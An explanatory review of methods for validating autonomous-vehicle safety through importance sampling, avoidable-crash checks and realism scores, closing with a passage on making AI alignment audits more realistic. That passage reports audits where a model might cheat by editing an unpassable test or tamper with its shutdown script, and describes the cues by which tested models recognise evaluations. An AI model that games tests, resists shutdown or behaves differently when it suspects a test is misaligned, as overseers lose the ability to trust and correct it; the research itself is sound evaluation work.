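The rule for choosing manoeuvres in the 2021 test was partly designed by hand and worked best over short distances. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) replaced part of the rule with a trained neural network. At each critical moment, the network sets the probability that the adversary makes its dangerous manoeuvre.

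In reinforcement learning, a network adjusts itself to earn a higher reward. The reward here is zero for a run without a crash. For a run with a crash, it is

−(weight under the distribution in training) × (weight under the distribution that produced the run).

On average, this equals the negative of the part of the estimate's variance that depends on the test distribution. The network therefore learns to make the estimate precise rather than to cause as many crashes as possible. A crash with a high weight brings a large penalty, so the network learns to make that kind of crash more common in the test, which lowers the weight.

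Ordinary reinforcement learning fails at this because uneventful driving adds the noise that Liu and Feng describe. The dense version removes the uneventful steps and connects the critical ones. Feng and colleagues compared the two on a simpler task, in which the network only had to make the tested car crash. The dense version discarded 99.3 percent of the steps and learned the task, while the ordinary version made no progress.

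On a simulated two-lane motorway, the trained test needed an average of 91,000 runs instead of 190 million, about 2,100 times fewer. The reduction was similar at a busy German roundabout. It was about 940 times for 25 km trips, where crude sampling needs fewer runs because there are more opportunities to crash in each one.

Feng and colleagues also tested a real car on two tracks. It ran Autoware, an open-source driving system, and reacted to simulated traffic. The estimates reached the required precision after 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other, compared with 25 million and 21 million for crude sampling. These speed-ups of more than 100,000 times are the largest they report, but also the least certain. Nobody can drive 21 million runs on a track, so the crude figure must have been calculated from the estimated crash rate. If the test missed some kinds of crash, that rate would be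 too low, which would make the crude figure too high and exaggerate the speed-up.

They saw such an underestimate in simulation. When the network was trained on runs generated with its own current settings, crashes became more frequent during training, but the finished test gave too low a crash rate. They solved this by generating the training runs from a fixed distribution. They could recognise the error because they had crude simulation results to compare it with, which an evaluator would not normally have.

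### Guarding against missed failures

Arief and colleagues work on what they call certifiable versions of importance sampling, which are meant to protect against this kind of underestimate. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022), from the same line of research, uses deep learning to design tests in which many quantities vary at once.

The certifiable approach works in two stages. The evaluator first simulates a broad range of scenarios and trains a neural network to separate the dangerous ones from the safe ones. The boundary is set wide enough that the dangerous region contains every failure, along with some safe scenarios. The evaluator then looks for the most probable points in this region and centres part of the test distribution on each, so a cluster of failures far from the others gets its own share of the tests.

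The test estimates how often traffic enters the dangerous region, which is an upper bound on the crash rate if the region contains every failure. Suppose the region is all cut-ins at 12 m or less, and one natural cut-in in 5,000 falls within it. The bound is then 20 in 100,000, nearly seven times the 3 in 100,000 of the earlier example. An evaluator can rely on this bound more safely than on an estimate that may have missed some failures, but it may be too high to show that a safe enough car is safe enough.

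The guarantee also depends on an assumption about the scenarios between the simulated ones. A common assumption is that danger increases in only one direction, for instance as the gap gets shorter. One safe run at 12 m then implies that all longer gaps are safe at the same speeds. This is reasonable for a car that simply brakes, but less so for one with several modes of behaviour. A gap of 11 m might trigger the emergency brake while a gap of 13 m does not, in which case the longer gap could be more dangerous.

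### The Driving Intelligence Test

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turns these methods into a procedure called the Driving Intelligence Test, which an independent body could use on any self-driving car without access to its software. The tested car drives whole laps in simulated traffic. Background drivers sometimes overlook a nearby vehicle for a while, at rates that Liu and colleagues adjusted to match crash records. At critical moments, importance sampling makes one vehicle's dangerous manoeuvres more likely.

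Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, the latest version of Autoware, in simulation. The simulated roads copy Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track, including its traffic lights and three roundabouts. After about 3,500 laps and 936 hours of driving, they estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles. Human drivers in Michigan have about 3 per million miles, so the software crashed roughly a thousand times as often. The estimate covers only the software's decisions, because the simulator gave it the true positions of all other road users. Errors in recognising them would cause more crashes.

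Liu and colleagues give no speed-up for this test, but one would matter little for software this unsafe. At 3 crashes per 1,000 miles, crude sampling would need about 10,000 simulated miles to estimate the crash rate to within 30 percent at 90 percent confidence. For a car as safe as a human driver, it would need about 10 million miles, so importance sampling is far more valuable there.

The estimate is also hard to reconcile with the 2023 track tests. If Feng and colleagues calculated their crude figure of 21 million runs for Mcity as they did in simulation, it corresponds to about one crash in 700,000 runs. Autoware.Universe crashed about once in 330 miles. The software version, route and traffic model all changed between the two studies, so the gap may have several causes. A difference this large is still a reason to treat each number as specific to its set-up.

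The individual failures are easier to check than the rate. In a small roundabout, the software sometimes planned a new path around a vehicle that was edging in, and then got stuck. Liu and colleagues reported this to the developers, who fixed it. The software also stopped in the middle of a junction for a car that was facing a red light, because its predictions ignored traffic lights, a limitation documented in its manual. Both were therefore real defects, not artifacts of the simulation.

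A third weakness did lead to crashes. When the software had right of way, it didn't slow down for an aggressive driver until that driver was already in its path. Liu and colleagues find this understandable but still count the crashes, as the probability view requires.

Liu and colleagues don't use natural probability for everything, however. A companion test checks 14 basic skills, such as responding to a cut-in or to a pedestrian, and Autoware.Universe passed 6 of them. For this test, they sort cut-ins by how hard the car would have to brake and include more of the difficult ones, regardless of how often they occur naturally. They leave out any that would require harder braking than the human drivers in their data ever managed. An unavoidable crash therefore counts towards the car's crash rate but can't make it fail a skill test.

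## The view that a fair test must be physically possible and avoidable

Some researchers would apply a limit like the one in Liu and colleagues' skill test to every generated scenario. They consider a test fair, however rare the situation, if everything in it could physically happen and the tested agent had some way to avoid the crash.

One argument for this view is that evaluators know the limits of motion much better than the probabilities of rare events. Anyone with the right equipment can measure how well a tyre grips a road, but an event that happens once in ten million miles may not appear in the records at all. The other argument is that an unavoidable crash shows nothing about an agent's ability to avoid crashes, because a perfect driver and a terrible one would get the same result. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) object in *ScenePilot* that such crashes confuse difficulty with physical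 invalidity.

### Physical limits

A car brakes and turns through its tyres, so their grip limits both. The largest possible acceleration in any direction is the friction coefficient times gravity. On a dry road this is about 0.8 × 9.81, or 7.8 m/s², and on a wet road it may be half as much. Braking and steering share this limit:

√(forward acceleration² + sideways acceleration²) ≤ 7.8 m/s²

A car that is already braking at 5 m/s² therefore has only 6 m/s² left for steering.

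Cut-in D breaks this limit. To cross a lane of width w in time t and end up driving straight, a car has to accelerate sideways for half the time and decelerate sideways for the other half, both at a rate of 4w/t². For D this is 4 × 3.5 / 0.3², or about 155 m/s², which is about 16 times gravity and 20 times what the tyres can deliver. The fastest crossing the tyres allow takes 1.3 s. An evaluator therefore needs only a rough estimate of the friction coefficient to reject D.

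Cars also can't move straight sideways or turn on the spot. Several generators enforce this with a kinematic bicycle model, which treats the car as a steered front wheel and a fixed rear wheel on a rigid frame. The model doesn't limit how hard the car accelerates, so a generator also needs the grip limit. The remaining checks are that vehicles don't overlap and that they stay on drivable parts of the map.

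Evaluators often set limits stricter than the physical ones. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, count a moment as infeasible if a vehicle's acceleration along the road exceeds 7 m/s², its sideways acceleration exceeds 3 m/s² or its jerk exceeds 12.65 m/s³. They take these bounds from United Nations vehicle rules. A driver who swerves hard on a dry road can exceed the sideways bound, so the check rejects some physically possible motion.

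Jerk is also hard to measure. Xiao and colleagues note that positions accurate to about a centimetre, sampled every 0.1 s, produce an apparent jerk of around 20 m/s³ even when the real motion is smooth. They smooth the positions before applying the check because measurement error could otherwise make genuine recordings look impossible.

### Avoidable by which driver

A, B and C all pass the physical checks, but whether a driver could avoid a crash in them depends on how quickly that driver reacts. The required decelerations given earlier assumed an instant response. With a reaction time of half a second, the tested car closes the gap by 5 m before it starts to brake. The required deceleration is then 3.3 m/s² in A and 10 m/s² in B, and in C the cars touch before braking begins. A dry road allows about 7.8 m/s², so a driver with this reaction time could not avoid a crash in B, although one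 who braked instantly could.

More generally, if the closing speed is v − u, the reaction time τ and the strongest braking a, the shortest gap at which braking is enough is

(v − u) · τ + (v − u)² / 2a.

For these cut-ins, the distance is 6.4 m for the driver who brakes instantly and 11.4 m for the one who takes half a second to react. *AuthSim* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses such distances to divide the road around the tested car into zones. Inside the shorter distance, a crash is inevitable. Between the two, the car can escape only by reacting faster than the assumed reaction time. *AuthSim* rewards the attacking vehicle for entering this middle zone, where B lies, so that it doesn't cut in too close for the car to avoid a crash.

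These figures leave out steering. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) cites research showing that drivers also steer when braking alone can't prevent a crash. In B, a driver who reacts instantly could easily steer clear if the next lane were free. A driver who takes half a second to react would have only half a second left to move 1.8 m sideways. That requires a lateral acceleration of 14.4 m/s², so steering doesn't help the slower driver either.

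### Rewinding a crash

After a crash in a simulator, the evaluator can go back and try a different response. Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2020) did this in *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* for a simple planner, the part of the software that decides how the car moves. The planner drove through junctions with two other vehicles, controlled by neural networks that had learned 50 driving styles. The researchers tested each style from 300 starting arrangements, for 15,000 runs in each of two traffic situations.

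After every crash, the program rewinds 2.0 s, a figure based on human reaction times, and tries up to 100 other settings of the same planner. If one avoids the crash, engineers know that the planner could have avoided it and which settings would have worked. If none does, a different driving policy takes over. Every 0.1 s, this policy samples 30 random actions and picks the one with the lowest estimated crash risk. Nishiyama and colleagues decided against full braking as the safe response because it can cause a rear-end collision. In the rerun, the other vehicles react to what happens instead of repeating their recorded movements.

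In one crash, the vehicle ahead stopped suddenly in a bend. The tested car braked, then accelerated again and hit it, because the planner only responded to vehicles within a certain angle. A wider angle should have prevented the crash. In a group of crashes that neither method could avoid, another vehicle had left its course and headed straight for the tested car.

With the 50 most varied driving styles, the runs produced 388 crashes. Other settings avoided 177 of them, and the replacement policy avoided another 116. These numbers are weak evidence about real roads, because the tested car drove at no more than 2 m/s and braked at no more than 1 m/s². From top speed it needed two seconds to stop, exactly the length of the rewind. A rewind of one second would probably have made many more crashes unavoidable.

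Finding a response that works proves that the crash was avoidable in the simulation, but a failed search doesn't prove that it was unavoidable, because an untried setting might have worked.

### Finding a way out of a generated crash

Generators can run a similar search before they accept a scenario. *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021) describes a generator called STRIVE, which starts from eight seconds of recorded city traffic, keeps the first two seconds and changes the other six.

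A neural network trained on such recordings represents each vehicle's future movement as a short list of numbers and estimates how likely that list is. A second network turns the numbers back into movement, using the bicycle model. STRIVE adjusts the numbers until another vehicle hits the tested car. It penalises unlikely movements, collisions between other vehicles and driving off the road. The penalty for unlikely movements barely applies to the vehicle closest to causing the crash, because the recordings contained no crashes and that vehicle rarely hit anything under the full penalty.

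The solution step then keeps the other vehicles on their new paths and adjusts only the tested car's numbers to search for a likely movement that avoids the crash. If the search fails, STRIVE discards the scenario.

Against a rule-based planner, STRIVE caused crashes in 27.4 percent of scenes, compared with 1.2 percent before it changed them, and it found a way to avoid most of these crashes. Rempe and colleagues also built a baseline that used the bicycle model but not the learned model of traffic, and compared the two generators on a car that repeated its recorded path. The baseline's attackers accelerated about twice as hard (2.00 versus 0.98 m/s²) and drove off the road more often (in 16.5 versus 10.8 percent of scenarios), and its crashes were less often avoidable. The learned model clearly helps, but some of STRIVE's attackers still left the road because a penalty discourages this without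 ruling it out.

The scenarios exposed a real limitation of the rule-based planner, which couldn't change lanes. Rempe and colleagues also used the scenarios to improve the planner by adding a second group of settings for dangerous situations and training a network to detect when they were needed. The crash rate on generated scenarios fell from 68.6 to 54.3 percent, while the rate in ordinary traffic stayed at 4.6 percent.

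The solution step is too generous because it knows the attacker's whole path in advance. This makes even C easy to avoid, since the tested car can slow to 20 m/s before the other car starts to move over. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, note that such solutions can react to an attack before it happens. In their generator, the tested car keeps to its original course until the attack has begun and a delay has passed.

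A quick check can also count unavoidable collisions as avoidable. *Teach-to-Crash* counts a collision as avoidable if, at some moment in the last two seconds, the tested car had 5 m of free space to the side or enough clear road ahead to stop by braking at 6.5 m/s². C counts as avoidable if the car has that much space beside it, even though steering clear would take 14.4 m/s² of lateral acceleration.

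### Generating only solvable scenarios

Checking scenarios afterwards wastes the work that went into those that fail. SaFeR, the generator by Cui and colleagues, checks at every step whether the tested car still has a way out. Let h(s) be 16 if the tested car and the attacker are within 0.3 m of each other in state s, and −1 otherwise. The value of a state is

V(s) = the minimum, over all ways of driving, of the maximum of h from then on.

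If V(s) is zero or less, at least one way of driving keeps the cars apart. The states where this is true form the largest feasible region.

Watching the tested car drive would show only part of this region, because a better driver could escape from more positions. Cui and colleagues therefore train a neural network to estimate V from 300,000 simulated interactions, with two driving programs and both ordinary and aggressive traffic. Training gives an action that turns out safer than the current estimate four times as much weight as one that turns out more dangerous, so the estimate moves towards the best responses in the data instead of the average one.

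From the attacker's 20 most probable movements, SaFeR then picks the one that brings the attacker closest to the tested car while V stays at or below zero, or the one with the lowest V if none meets this condition. SaFeR had a collision rate of 0.761 and a solution rate of 0.865, compared with 0.536 and 0.719 on the same scenes for FREA, an earlier generator that also uses a feasible region. SaFeR's collision rate fell to 0.203 when it chose from 10 movements instead of 20.

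Cui and colleagues show that the region with no escape grows as the attacker's speed rises from 2 to 6 m/s, as expected. This supports the general shape of the learned boundary but not its exact position. The boundary could be misplaced in either direction, so SaFeR may accept some scenarios that no driver could escape and reject some that a good driver could handle.

Ruan and colleagues calculate the boundary between avoidable and unavoidable crashes instead of learning it. Their generator, ScenePilot, calculates the distance two vehicles need if both brake as hard as they can without any reaction delay. It compares this with the actual clearance, both along the road and across it, and allows for how far the cars could move apart sideways before contact. The resulting feasibility score is negative when neither braking nor steering could prevent a crash. A neural network separately estimates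 how likely a vehicle driven by the tested software is to crash.

ScenePilot looks for scenarios with a positive feasibility score in which the driving software still crashes the car. If the score is below a chosen threshold, or about to fall below it, the attacker learns to raise the score again. Otherwise, it learns to increase the risk. Raising the threshold gives the tested car more room. During training, the car crashed in 37.6 percent of runs with thresholds between 0 and 0.1, and in none at 0.35.

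On SafeBench, a standard set of simulated traffic situations, ScenePilot's collision rate was 0.893, compared with 0.831 for ChatScene, the best of seven other generators. The three driving programs in this comparison were very simple. They received only four numbers about their surroundings, and only one of these concerned other traffic, by indicating whether there was a vehicle in front. In a separate test with left turns, TransFuser, a program that works from raw sensor data, crashed in only 16 percent of ScenePilot's scenarios.

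The retraining results are more informative. Ruan and colleagues trained one of the simple programs further on generated scenarios and tested it on new routes. Its crash rate fell from 0.854 to 0.072 with ScenePilot's scenarios and to 0.134 with ChatScene's. This supports the idea that solvable crashes make good training material, though ChatScene's scenarios worked better in both situations with an obstacle.

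The physical limit in ScenePilot also depends on its settings. Ruan and colleagues assume that the tested car can brake at no more than 3.0 m/s². From 30 m/s, it would need 150 m to stop, instead of the 58 m possible on a dry road. A car with this limit couldn't avoid B by braking, even if it started braking immediately. An evaluator who copied the setting would discard scenarios that an ordinary car can survive.

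### The careful and competent driver

Regulators need a standard that manufacturers can't choose for themselves. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane automatically. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2023) quotes its requirement that such a system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable". A collision is preventable if a skilled and attentive human driver would have avoided it in simulation.

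*Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) describes two computer models of such a driver, both based on the regulation. One brakes at 6 m/s², starting 0.35 s after the time to collision falls below a threshold. The other first releases the accelerator and then brakes at up to 7.59 m/s². Xiao and colleagues use a third model, which reacts after 0.75 s and gradually increases its braking to at most 6 m/s².

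The table shows the shortest gap at which some of these drivers could avoid a crash by braking when the car cutting in is 10 m/s slower. In this calculation, each driver starts to react when the other car arrives in the lane and then brakes as hard as its limits allow.

| Driver | Reaction time | Strongest braking | Shortest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant braker, dry road | 0 s | 7.8 m/s² | 6.4 m |
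| Half-second driver, dry road | 0.5 s | 7.8 m/s² | 11.4 m |
| Time-to-collision rule | 0.35 s | 6 m/s² | 11.8 m |
| Instant braker, ScenePilot's limit | 0 s | 3 m/s² | 16.7 m |
| Driver used by Xiao and colleagues | 0.75 s | 6 m/s², reached gradually | 18.1 m |

All five drivers can avoid A, and none can avoid C. A cut-in at 15 m would be a fair test by the standards of the first three drivers but not the other two.

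Xiao and colleagues use a simulated reference driver to decide which crashes count against the tested software. Every 0.1 s, their generator, CARS, chooses the most threatening nearby vehicle as the attacker. A model trained on recorded traffic proposes the attacker's movements, and reinforcement learning adjusts this model to cause crashes. The reward they list has no term for avoidability, so CARS checks it afterwards by replaying each crash with the attacker on the same path and the reference driver in place of the tested software. The reference driver can brake but not steer. If it avoids the crash, the crash counts against the software.

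The main reference driver avoided 88.7 percent of the 408 city-traffic crashes generated by CARS. A Japanese model of a careful driver avoided 79.7 percent, and a model based on formal rules for safe distances avoided 97.1 percent. All three avoided the same 73.8 percent. The main driver avoided fewer than half of the crashes from each of the three other generators. Those generators' attackers broke the motion limits in 13 to 73 percent of time steps, compared with 0.04 percent for CARS.

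One of those generators was STRIVE, and the main reference driver avoided only 7.3 percent of STRIVE's crashes. Rempe and colleagues had found solutions for more than 80 percent of the crashes they generated. The studies tested different software and also used different criteria for whether a crash could be avoided. STRIVE's solution step can steer and has advance information about what will happen, whereas the reference driver can only brake, and only after a delay.

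Xiao and colleagues argue that at least 88.7 percent of the crashes were avoidable, since a driver who could also steer would avoid at least as many. By the same reasoning, the lower bound could be 97.8 percent, the share that at least one of the three drivers avoided. However, the replay subtracts the reference driver's braking from the tested car's recorded speed. If the software was already braking, the replay combines both, and the total may exceed what the reference driver could achieve, or even what the tyres allow. The bound is reliable only for crashes in which this didn't happen.

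A reference driver that can't steer is also a poor standard where paths curve. The main reference driver avoided only 57.5 percent of the crashes that CARS generated at a German roundabout. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their verdicts are strongest for conflicts along a lane.

### Objections and replies

Supporters of the probability view object that a test without unavoidable crashes gives too favourable a picture, because real traffic includes them. Liu and colleagues count these crashes in the crash rate but not in a test of skill. This only partly answers the objection, because a skilled driver can also make an unavoidable crash less severe. In C, a car that brakes instantly at 7.8 m/s² hits the other car at a relative speed of 4.7 m/s instead of 10 m/s. By the accident formula given earlier, this makes the probability of a death about a twentieth as high. A yes-or-no check for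 avoidability would not capture this difference. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes efforts both to avoid causing collisions and to mitigate those that result from other drivers' speeding or inattention.

A more serious difficulty is that an agent may be to blame for getting into a position where failure is unavoidable. Suppose a child steps out from behind a van 10 m ahead. A driver with a half-second reaction time needs about 19 m to stop from 50 km/h but less than 9 m from 30 km/h. At 50 km/h, the driver cannot avoid the crash once the child appears, but a careful driver would have passed the van more slowly. CARS would miss this mistake because it gives its reference driver the same speed as the tested car.

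An evaluator can respond by starting the check earlier. In a sense this is always necessary, since every crash becomes unavoidable at some point. For this reason, Ruan and colleagues ignore the last 0.8 s before a collision when they count infeasible moments. But if the check starts early enough, almost every crash counts as avoidable, because the car could have taken another road. Nishiyama and colleagues kept their rewind short because a longer one could change the whole run. How far back to go depends on what a driver should have anticipated, so no calculation from physics can settle it.

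The choice of reference driver raises a similar problem, as the spread from 79.7 to 97.1 percent shows. Xiao and colleagues recommend reporting the crashes on which the models disagree, because the verdict on those crashes depends on the model. De Gelder and Op den Camp suggest replacing the yes-or-no verdict with a probability. They simulate a human driver whose responses vary, run the same scenario many times and record how often the driver crashes. Both proposals show the uncertainty, but someone still has to decide how good a driver the software should match.

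Finally, the rule gives no way to rank the tests that pass. A cut-in that happens every day and one that happens once in a billion miles are equally fair if both are avoidable. Regulation 157 addresses this by also requiring that a collision be foreseeable, which de Gelder and Op den Camp define by how often the scenario occurs. If a car meets ten cut-ins an hour and the threshold is one event per 10,000 hours, the foreseeable range must include all but one cut-in in 100,000. To find the limit of that range, an evaluator must estimate the probability of very rare cut-ins, which the use of physical limits was meant to avoid.

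## The view that a realistic test is one that cannot be told from a real record

A scenario can be physically possible and still look wrong. For example, a simulated car might cut in gently and leave plenty of room, but stay exactly 1.50 m from the lane marking and not react to a lorry drifting towards it. An evaluator could write a rule against each oddity but would soon find more, so some researchers compare generated behaviour directly with recorded behaviour instead. They consider a test realistic if a statistical measure, or a judge who sees both, cannot distinguish it from a real record.

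Simulated traffic can behave unrealistically without breaking any physical law. In *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) point out that vehicles on fixed recorded paths seem far too aggressive, while vehicles that follow simple driving rules are too accommodating.

### A realism score for simulated traffic

Montali and colleagues set up a public competition to measure this kind of realism. Entrants receive about one second of a recorded traffic scene, with a map, and simulate the next eight seconds 32 times for up to 128 road users. They need many runs because a driver at a junction might turn or wait, and the recording shows only one outcome. A good generator should make the recorded outcome likely, but doesn't have to reproduce it in every run.

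A whole traffic scene has too many dimensions to calculate its likelihood directly, so the score uses separate features. Waymo's *Sim Agents* describes the current version, which has ten. Four concern motion: speed, acceleration, turning speed, and turning acceleration. Three concern interaction: collisions, distance to the nearest object, and time to collision. The other three concern the map: leaving the road, distance to the road's edge, and running a red light.

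For each road user and feature, the scoring program sorts the simulated values into a histogram and finds the share in the same bin as the recorded value. It takes the geometric mean of these shares over time, then a weighted average over the features.

For example, 32 runs of 80 steps give 2,560 simulated speeds for one car. Suppose half of them lie between 9 and 10 m/s and a quarter between 8 and 9 m/s, while the recorded car spent half its time in each range. The likelihood for speed is √(0.5 × 0.25), or 0.35. A generator that copied the recording 32 times would put half its speeds in each range and score only 0.5, because the histogram ignores when each speed occurred.

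Even a perfect copy of the recordings therefore scores below 1. In 2023 it scored 0.722 overall, which Montali and colleagues treated as the practical ceiling. The best entry scored 0.645, and cars that kept their speed and direction scored 0.287.

Waymo has changed the features since then, so newer scores are not comparable with the earlier ones. *AutoWorld* (2026) reports 0.7865 for its own generator and 0.7857 for another, RLFTSim. *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives 0.7855 for a third, SMART-R1, and 0.3985 for agents that keep a constant speed and direction. Waymo is not holding a formal competition in 2026, but the leaderboards remain open, according to its *Challenges*.

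The scores of these three generators are within 0.001 of each other, which suggests that the score no longer separates the best ones. One of the three was trained with the score as a reward, as *RLFTSim* (2026) describes, so its high score is weaker evidence of realism in anything the ten features leave out.

### How a good average can hide a bad tail

Suppose one recorded scene in 10,000 contains a cut-in as close as C. A generator that never produces such cut-ins might score zero on that scene, but its average would fall by at most 0.0001, an eighth of the gap between *AutoWorld* and RLFTSim.

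Artifacts also have little effect on the score, which measures how well the runs cover the recorded values. Impossible values matter only because they take up space in the histogram. If the impossible cut-in D appears in one of the 32 runs, it takes up three of the 2,560 simulated steps, or about 0.1 percent, so the score hardly changes unless D causes a crash.

The competition may have encouraged entrants to leave out real dangers. Several entrants designed their generators to avoid collisions. Montali and colleagues describe this as "trimming the tail of the distribution", since distracted drivers do exist. They add that the recordings contain few such events. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) gives the same scarcity as the reason driver models fitted to ordinary traffic fail to reproduce collision risk.

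Giving crashes extra weight only partly solves this. In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse analysed a version of the score in which collisions and leaving the road make up half of the total. It registers only whether a road user collided during a run, not how often or how badly. When Cornelisse copied clean recordings 32 times, the copies scored 0.82. Inserting one false collision in every run reduced the score to 0.57, but inserting one at every step of a single run barely affected it.

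The recordings are also less reliable than the view assumes. In 5,000 recorded scenes, Cornelisse found that 4.2 percent of the trajectories included a collision and 16.3 percent left the road. She attributes the collisions almost entirely to labelling errors. For example, a box drawn slightly too large around a parked car could create a false collision. A hypothetical driver that otherwise matched the recordings but never crashed or left the road scored 0.72, which would rank it 35th of 36 on the leaderboard. The ranking is approximate because she used training scenes and the leaderboard uses test scenes. Still, a generator can apparently score higher by reproducing the errors in the data than by driving well.

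*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with real generators. SMART, which learned by imitating the full set of Waymo recordings, had the highest realism score, 0.755, but a collision rate of 6.1 percent when it controlled every road user. A lower-scoring model that learned mostly by driving among copies of itself, with three hours of human data, had a rate of 0.2 percent. An evaluator who chose SMART for its realism would get many crashes caused by the generator.

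A partial remedy is to report such events separately. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) does this for all moving road users, because the official score covers only some of them.

### Real and simulated collisions

The Sim Agents score compares ordinary traffic, but an evaluator may care more about whether generated crashes resemble real ones. *Synthetic vs. Real*, by Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi of Lund University and King's College London, compared 1,049 simulated collisions with 282 real ones. The simulated collisions came from DeepScenario, a public collection generated by a program searching for failures in Baidu's Apollo driving software. The real ones came from reports that companies testing self-driving cars must file in California.

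The researchers could extract five attributes from both sets: weather, lighting, road surface, road condition and type of collision. It was raining in 49.19 percent of the simulated collisions and 4.97 percent of the real ones. Pedestrians were involved in 10.11 percent of the simulated collisions and one of the real ones (0.36 percent). Rear-end collisions made up 41 percent of the simulated collisions and 63 percent of the real ones.

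Most of the difference in weather arises because DeepScenario offered only sun and rain and used them about equally. The real figures don't show how dangerous rain is either, because they depend on when the companies chose to test, which the reports don't include.

Song and colleagues also compared individual collisions by turning the attributes of each one into a list of zeros and ones and measuring its distance from the real cases. By this measure, the simulated collisions were similar to real ones. A set of tests can therefore have the wrong mix even if each test resembles something that happened. Importance weights could correct the mix if someone knew the natural frequencies.

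Matching the real mix is also not always wise. If DeepScenario had the real share of pedestrian crashes, it would contain about 4 of them instead of 106, too few to learn much about how the software responds to pedestrians.

The five attributes are also little help in judging whether a crash could happen. Cut-ins B and D could both lead to a rear-end collision on a dry road in clear daylight, which would make them identical in this comparison. The attributes don't record simulator faults either, such as one DeepScenario's first author described to the researchers, in which a vehicle could fly into the air abnormally after a collision.

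### Plausible surroundings for a language model

A language-model agent's surroundings obey no physical laws, so a test scenario is plausible if it is consistent with real use. An evaluator has to check whether people write such requests, whether tools return such output, and whether the details fit together.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes an attempt to automate part of this check. Petri is an open-source tool in which an auditor improvises a scenario from a short instruction, called a seed. The new version adds a realism classifier, a language model that reviews each of the auditor's actions before the tested model sees it. If an action seems too implausible, the classifier sends it back to the auditor to rewrite.

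The classifier should leave some suspicious details in place. Anthropic adopts a distinction from the UK AI Security Institute between two sources of evaluation awareness. Task cues are part of the situation under test, such as an agent's unusual authority, access to secrets or contradictory goals. Without them, the auditor would be running a different test. Environment cues come from poor execution, such as a user who behaves oddly, tool replies that contradict each other, or an obviously planted temptation. An evaluator can remove these without changing the purpose of the test.

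The boundary is often unclear. An unlocked folder of passwords may be both the temptation the test needs and the detail that reveals it is a test. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier sometimes intervenes too much or too little.

Anthropic's researchers also rewrote the seeds by hand. They added specific names and places, removed phrases that hinted at a lack of oversight, and made opportunities for misconduct come later and stand out less. Some tested models then overlooked those opportunities, so a more realistic audit may also be less likely to catch misconduct.

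On Claude models, the classifier alone reduced evaluation awareness by a median of 37.2 percent, the rewritten seeds alone by 21.7 percent, and both together by 47.3 percent. These are relative reductions, so using both would lower a rate of 20 percent to about 10.5 percent. If the two measures worked independently, the combined reduction would be about 51 percent, which is close to the observed figure and suggests that they mostly fixed different problems.

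These figures cover only cases where the tested model wrote that it suspected a test. A model that detected the test but didn't mention it would count as unaware.

### The realism win rate

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, use a measure that doesn't depend on what the tested model says. A judge, which is itself a language model, reads one audit transcript and one transcript from real use, and decides which is more realistic. The researchers repeat this with many real transcripts and calculate

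realism win rate = pairings in which the judge takes the audit for the real transcript / all pairings.

If the judge mistakes the audit for the real transcript in 8 of 25 pairings, the audit's win rate is 32 percent. If the judge could only guess, the win rate would average 50 percent. The win rate depends on which real transcripts the researchers choose and on the judge's errors, so win rates from different studies are not directly comparable.

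Kissane and colleagues first applied the measure to coding audits. In five scenarios, the user asked the tested model to fix a bug without changing the tests. No correct program could pass one of the tests, and the researchers checked whether the model would cheat by editing it. The average win rate was 4.6 percent when the auditor had to invent everything. It rose to 32.8 percent over 50 audits when the researchers gave the auditor a library of real system prompts (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model), real tool definitions and real codebases.

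In its reasoning, the judge flagged audits as "too clean" much less often when they used real material. It flagged inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because a real codebase gives the auditor more details to keep track of.

Real material did little to help in a scenario with higher stakes. The tested model learned that a new version was about to replace it and had the chance to tamper with the shutdown script. Even with the library, the win rate stayed near 0 percent. Kissane and colleagues then rewrote the seed in more detail and placed the shutdown in the middle of a long research task, which raised the win rate to 15.0 percent. Adding the library raised it only to 19.3 percent. According to Anthropic, the main giveaway was the task, and better surroundings could do little about it.

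### Realistic sentences in an unrealistic conversation

Researchers have no codebase to borrow for chat audits, so they tried to make the simulated user write more like a person. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes language models that learned from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, how to write opening messages. The auditor described a message, and one of these models wrote it. The audits tested for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

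The win rate for the first message alone rose from 23 to 47 percent, close to guessing, but the win rate for whole audits did not improve. The judge cited unrealistic user behaviour in 7 percent of cases, down from 21 percent, but it still cited the harmful subject matter and the neat way the story developed. People in a crisis rarely describe it in orderly stages, each a little more alarming than the last. Making each message realistic by itself can't fix this, because the problem is in how the messages follow one another.

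### Revising every action

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, try to improve the whole conversation by spending more computation on each of the auditor's actions. They call the method critique refinement:

1. The auditor drafts its next action, such as a user message or a tool reply.
2. A second copy of the tested model reads the conversation so far and explains what makes the draft look like a test.
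3. The auditor revises the draft.
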